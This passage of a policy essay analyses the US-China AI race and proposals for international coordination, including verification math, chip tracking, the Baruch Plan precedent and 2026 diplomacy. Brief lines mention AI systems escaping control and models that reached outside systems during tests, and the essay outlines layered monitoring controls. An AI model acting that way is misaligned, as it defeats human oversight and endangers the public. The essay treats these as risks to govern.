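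None of this helps if nobody can control the system. An American superintelligence that escaped control would be as dangerous as a Chinese one, so a democracy that takes more risks to win gives up some of the safety it was racing for. By September, Amodei had shifted his emphasis from outpacing autocracies to slowing the whole industry, though he still thought the United States could do this without losing its lead.

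## International coordination as an answer to the race

A country that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Gaining more time than that would require an agreement that covers every country able to train a leading model.

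If winning the race would give a decisive lead, governments have a reason to coordinate instead of racing. Suppose officials in Washington think they have a 70% chance of winning control of the world and a 30% chance of losing it to Beijing. They might give up their chance of winning to remove the risk of losing, and Beijing, with worse odds, should be even more willing to do the same. Roussel and colleagues calculated that a government that also fears losing control of the system has a selfish reason to pause.

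But the prospect of a decisive lead also gives states a reason to cheat on an agreement to pause. A state that kept working in secret while its rivals paused would have no competition. Most agreements also rely on punishing violations afterward. A country that exceeds its fishing quota this year, for example, can expect a smaller one next year. Other states couldn't punish a state that had a decisive lead, so they would have to detect its cheating before it finished building the system.

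### How likely detection has to be

Let W be what a cheater gains by building the system in secret, and F what it loses if the others catch it in time, for example through sanctions or sabotage. If the chance of catching it is d, cheating pays when (1 − d)W is greater than dF. To deter it, the others need

d > W / (W + F)

The cheater may also lose control of what it builds. If this happens with probability p and the cheater would lose D in the resulting disaster, its expected gain from an undetected project falls from W to (1 − p)W − pD. In this table, F is 10 and D is 100.

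| Value of the prize (W) | Detection needed if the cheater sees no danger | Detection needed if it sees a 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | None |
| 30 | 75% | 29% |
| 100 | 91% | 86% |
| 300 | 97% | 96% |

Inspectors need to catch half the cheats if winning the race brings only a useful advantage, or none if governments are worried enough about the technology. If winning brings a decisive lead, inspectors need to catch nearly all of them, and fear of losing control makes little difference. When the value of winning (W) is 100, raising the penalty for cheating (F) from 10 to 100 lowers the detection rate needed from 91% to 50%. But cheaters are least likely to believe threats of the heaviest penalties, such as air strikes on a nuclear power's data centres.

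Inspectors usually get more than one chance to find a secret project. If they have a 10% chance each month, they will catch a two-year project 92% of the time, a one-year project 72% of the time and a six-month project 47% of the time. In the table's third row, only the two-year project is likely enough to fail. An agreement is therefore easier to police if it stops development well short of superintelligence. If governments waited until an intelligence explosion was about to begin, a cheater might need only months or weeks to finish.

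False alarms are a further difficulty. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country is cheating, and the monitoring system raises an alarm for 90% of cheats but also for 10% of innocent countries. Only about a third of its alarms would be genuine (0.045 / 0.14). Governments would need a way to investigate an alarm before acting on it, since otherwise they would usually punish an innocent country.

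### Five designs

Proposals for coordination differ most in what they would do to the country that is ahead.

| Design | What it limits | Who checks | Enforcement | The leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-run non-proliferation | Other countries' chips and advanced projects | The leader and its allies | Export controls and the withdrawal of shared benefits | Keeps its lead |
| Joint international project | Advanced AI outside the project | The member states | Members close competing projects at home and put pressure on outsiders | Shares its lead with the members |
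| Verified halt | Large training runs and some research | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Domestic law, sanctions and stronger measures against holdouts | Gives up its lead |
| Openness between the United States and China | Secrecy | Each country watches the other | Each can respond to what it sees | Shares its methods but may keep its advantage in chips |
| Pacing | The speed of progress at the frontier | Evaluators working inside the companies | Law in democracies and diplomacy with China | Tries to keep its lead |

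Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* each propose a version of the leader-run regime, in which democracies would first get well ahead, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. The model is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology, which led to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty has probably kept many countries from building a bomb, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. The plan also doesn't end the race, because it depends on one side winning first. China, a few months behind, would have to stop trying to catch up and trust the United States to keep sharing.

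A joint project would remove the fear that another country will win, because every member would own the result. I. J. Good wanted something similar in 1962, with the United Nations controlling the only "oracle". But members could fight over who directs the project, and their scientists could take its methods home. The project would also need a way to stop non-members from building their own system. More fundamentally, Scher and colleagues object that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, and an international body wouldn't know either.

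A draft international agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aims to stop anyone from building a powerful AI system, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Training a model with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is deliberately low, and it would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

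Scher and colleagues are unusually frank about the drawbacks of their draft agreement, which include lost benefits from better AI, some added risk of authoritarian abuse, the leak of sensitive information to inspectors, losses for industry and the end of the American lead. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, and they include a staged version that builds up to the full agreement.

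*AI 2040* relies on openness between the United States and China. Openness has an advantage over inspection, because a government that has already shown a rival its methods has less to fear from the rival's inspectors. Openness also makes a surprise less likely. But the country ahead in algorithms would give away more than it received, and other countries or criminals might obtain what the two shared. If both sides knew the same methods, the one with more chips would still be ahead, which might make openness more acceptable to the United States than to China.

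### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wants companies to keep training models but to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so.

Amodei's plan begins with evaluators who work inside each laboratory with much the same access as employees. They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its promises, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with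 authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI can be built safely, and he does not want to lose its benefits or have authoritarian states build it first. He therefore argues that the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

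Those controls are essential to the plan. Suppose American companies develop AI at half their normal speed and Chinese companies continue at full speed. A six-month lead would disappear after a year, and the Americans would have gained only six months for safety work. To gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants, they would need to start 12 to 24 months ahead, unless China slowed down too. The lead is three to seven months by public measures. This calculation is a little pessimistic, because Chinese laboratories learn from American ones and would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down.

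China objects to the controls, however. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Under Amodei's plan, China would have to cooperate with a country that is trying to keep it behind. This could still work, since Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the arms-control talks of the Cold War. But the Soviet Union gained limits on American weapons in return, and it is less clear what China would gain from slowing the race if it was still meant to stay behind.

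Anthropic would gain something. If every developer slows down equally, their order stays the same, with Anthropic narrowly in front.

### Chips, power and inspectors

Verification is most practical for hardware, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues propose that governments track every new chip from the factory and search for existing ones using sales records, intelligence, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

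A cheater would have more to hide with a larger training run. The figures below are for a 100-day run on H100s, each assumed to perform 10^15 useful operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling.

| Size of training run | H100 chips | Cost of chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | About 120 | $3.6 million | 0.16 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | About 1,200 | $36 million | 1.6 megawatts |
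| 10^26 operations | About 12,000 | $360 million | 16 megawatts |

A 16-megawatt site needs a substantial grid connection and gives off a lot of heat, so investigators have a fair chance of finding it, though it could pass for an ordinary data centre. A 0.16-megawatt site draws about as much power as 130 American homes, so electricity records are almost useless for finding it. A cheater could also split the smallest run among eight clusters, none above the 16-chip limit, if the clusters could work together over ordinary connections.

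Developing a model that surpasses today's best would take far more chips than a single training run, because developers would also need chips for experiments. This would make the project easier to find. Repeating what others had already done would not require these extra chips.

Old chips are the weak point in international coordination. Nanos and colleagues estimated that 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips had been smuggled. That would be enough for about 90 simultaneous runs of the largest size in the table. Analysts can estimate the total from trade data without knowing which building each chip is in.

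Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to work out what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors start by distinguishing inference, which means running an existing model, from training a new one. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking and let owners use the chips more freely. But reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training generating answers to practice problems, as it does when answering customers.

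### Better algorithms on the same chips

Counting chips doesn't show how well a laboratory uses them. If researchers could train a model of a given quality each year with a third of the compute needed the year before, then after a little over four years a legal run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as good as one that takes 10^26 today. Kaplan put most of the Claude models of 2026 below 10^26, so a fixed limit on compute would eventually allow the systems it was meant to prevent.

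Governments could lower the limit every year, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under control. Scher and colleagues would instead prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. They acknowledge that improvements in AI could make the agreement less effective.

A ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on data centres. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without being monitored, can complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week. A small group could therefore try 50 ideas a year at that scale without breaking either compute limit. Some of those ideas would fail in larger models, but a government preparing to cheat could collect the promising ones and test them all at once on the day it left the agreement.

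AI systems that can do AI research would make cheating on an international agreement a bigger problem. People could go on using existing models under the draft agreement, so a cheater would already have capable assistants that don't resign or talk to journalists. The draft, published in November 2025, was expected to be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. AI has since taken over much more of the research at Anthropic.

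Evaluators embedded in the laboratories could see much of what can't be learned from satellite images and chip counts. They can read experiment logs, ask researchers what they are working on and notice when a team disappears. They need a great deal of access, and a competitor would like to know what they learn. Anthropic redacted much of METR's published assessment for that reason, and a company would be even warier of an evaluator who reported to a rival government.

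### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to hand atomic energy to an international body. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a public-utility chief, had concluded in March that inspectors alone could not stop countries from diverting uranium from power stations to bombs. It wanted an international authority to own or control the mines and the dangerous plants. This would simplify inspection, because any national uranium mine would be a violation and nobody would have to prove what it was for. A joint AI project would have the same advantage if it alone could run large clusters, because inspectors would not have to determine whether a cluster elsewhere was being used for training or inference.

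Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that violators should be certain to face punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and they would discuss controls separately. His proposal also kept the veto. On 30 December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan needed Soviet consent and never took effect.

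The order of the steps mattered because the two countries started from different positions. If the arrangement had collapsed after a few years, American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have stopped before learning how. Stalin would also have had to admit foreign inspectors to a closed country and accept punishment from a body in which the United States could usually count on a majority. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

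The Soviet Union would probably have rejected the committee's original version too, though some historians blame Baruch's additions for the failure. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and had spies inside the American programme, so he had reason to think he would have his own bomb in a few years whatever he signed.

A bargain over AI would be more even than one over nuclear weapons, since China already has models a few months behind the best American ones and would not be giving up the chance to develop a capability it had never had. It would also be harder to verify, because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which somebody has to mine or make, while a better training method may take only a few pages of text to describe.

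### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

China has called for international rules on AI for several years. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai. A year later President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should share governance rules and technical standards. None of these proposals limits how capable a model may be. They also suit a country that is behind, because common rules would constrain the leader while shared technology would help the countries behind it, but that doesn't mean they are insincere.

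Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists only two agreements on AI. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working-level contacts were important.

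The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the US-China talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The name therefore does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to use their dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race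 with China* (2026) notes that neither country committed to slowing AI development.

The incident channel has no published rules either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has to admit inspectors or disclose a training run. The channel could still be valuable if a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, because Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. That would reduce the risk of an accidental war, but would give neither side a reason to stop racing.

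Officials had hoped for more from the next meeting, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported in October that the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result. On 19 November Xi called for them to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump told the leaders that he opposed outside regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as rejecting "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". The second wording would rule out strict domestic laws as well as international ones. In both reports he also accepted that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

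China's account of Trump and Xi's meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Five days later, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption to the article still described the countries' AI dialogue as due in November.

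Modest contacts between rival governments sometimes lead to larger agreements. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, whereas in 2026 neither government had publicly proposed a limit on AI to the other.

### The White House Accord

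Trump obtained a separate promise from American companies on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document of two pages including the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including any unintended hacking.
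- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the people responsible for all this.

The section on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could become a basis for the coordination Amodei wants among democracies.

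The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. In the terms of the cheating example, F is close to zero, so even the certainty of being caught would deter a company only if it feared for its reputation or expected a law to follow. The accord also does not slow anyone down, since a company could satisfy all four layers and start a larger training run the next day. The accord has no Chinese signatories, and each company chooses its own auditor.

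Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks congratulated the companies on accepting responsibility for safety. The accord leaves room for later laws. Trump signed it as part of an effort to keep the United States ahead without new regulation. He never presented it as an attempt to end the race, so it would be unfair to fault it for failing to do so.

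### Dominance before agreement

Trump has consistently prioritized American leadership in AI. He made dominance the goal of his AI Action Plan in 2025. According to The Straits Times, when he agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

People who put dominance first have a serious argument that, because verification is difficult, an agreement may bind an open society more tightly than a closed one. Suppose outsiders would catch a secret American project 90% of the time, thanks to leaks and a free press, but a Chinese one only 50% of the time. With the same penalty as before, the United States would cheat only for a prize worth more than 90, while China would cheat for any prize worth more than 10. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections,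 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Chip inspections would narrow the difference in how easily open and closed societies can hide violations of an agreement, because inspections rely less on journalists and whistleblowers, and the most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan. Some difference would remain, because closed societies can hide research on algorithms more easily.

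Advocates of dominance also expect a stronger America to get better terms. Their best precedent is the 1987 treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles on land. Moscow had been deploying such missiles for years, and agreed to scrap them only after NATO had put its own in Western Europe. But NATO was responding to missiles the Soviet Union already had, and its own could not have disarmed the country. A bid for decisive superiority in AI would threaten to disarm China, and might lead it to sabotage the project instead of signing a treaty. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and still could not get an agreement. It signed its first treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.
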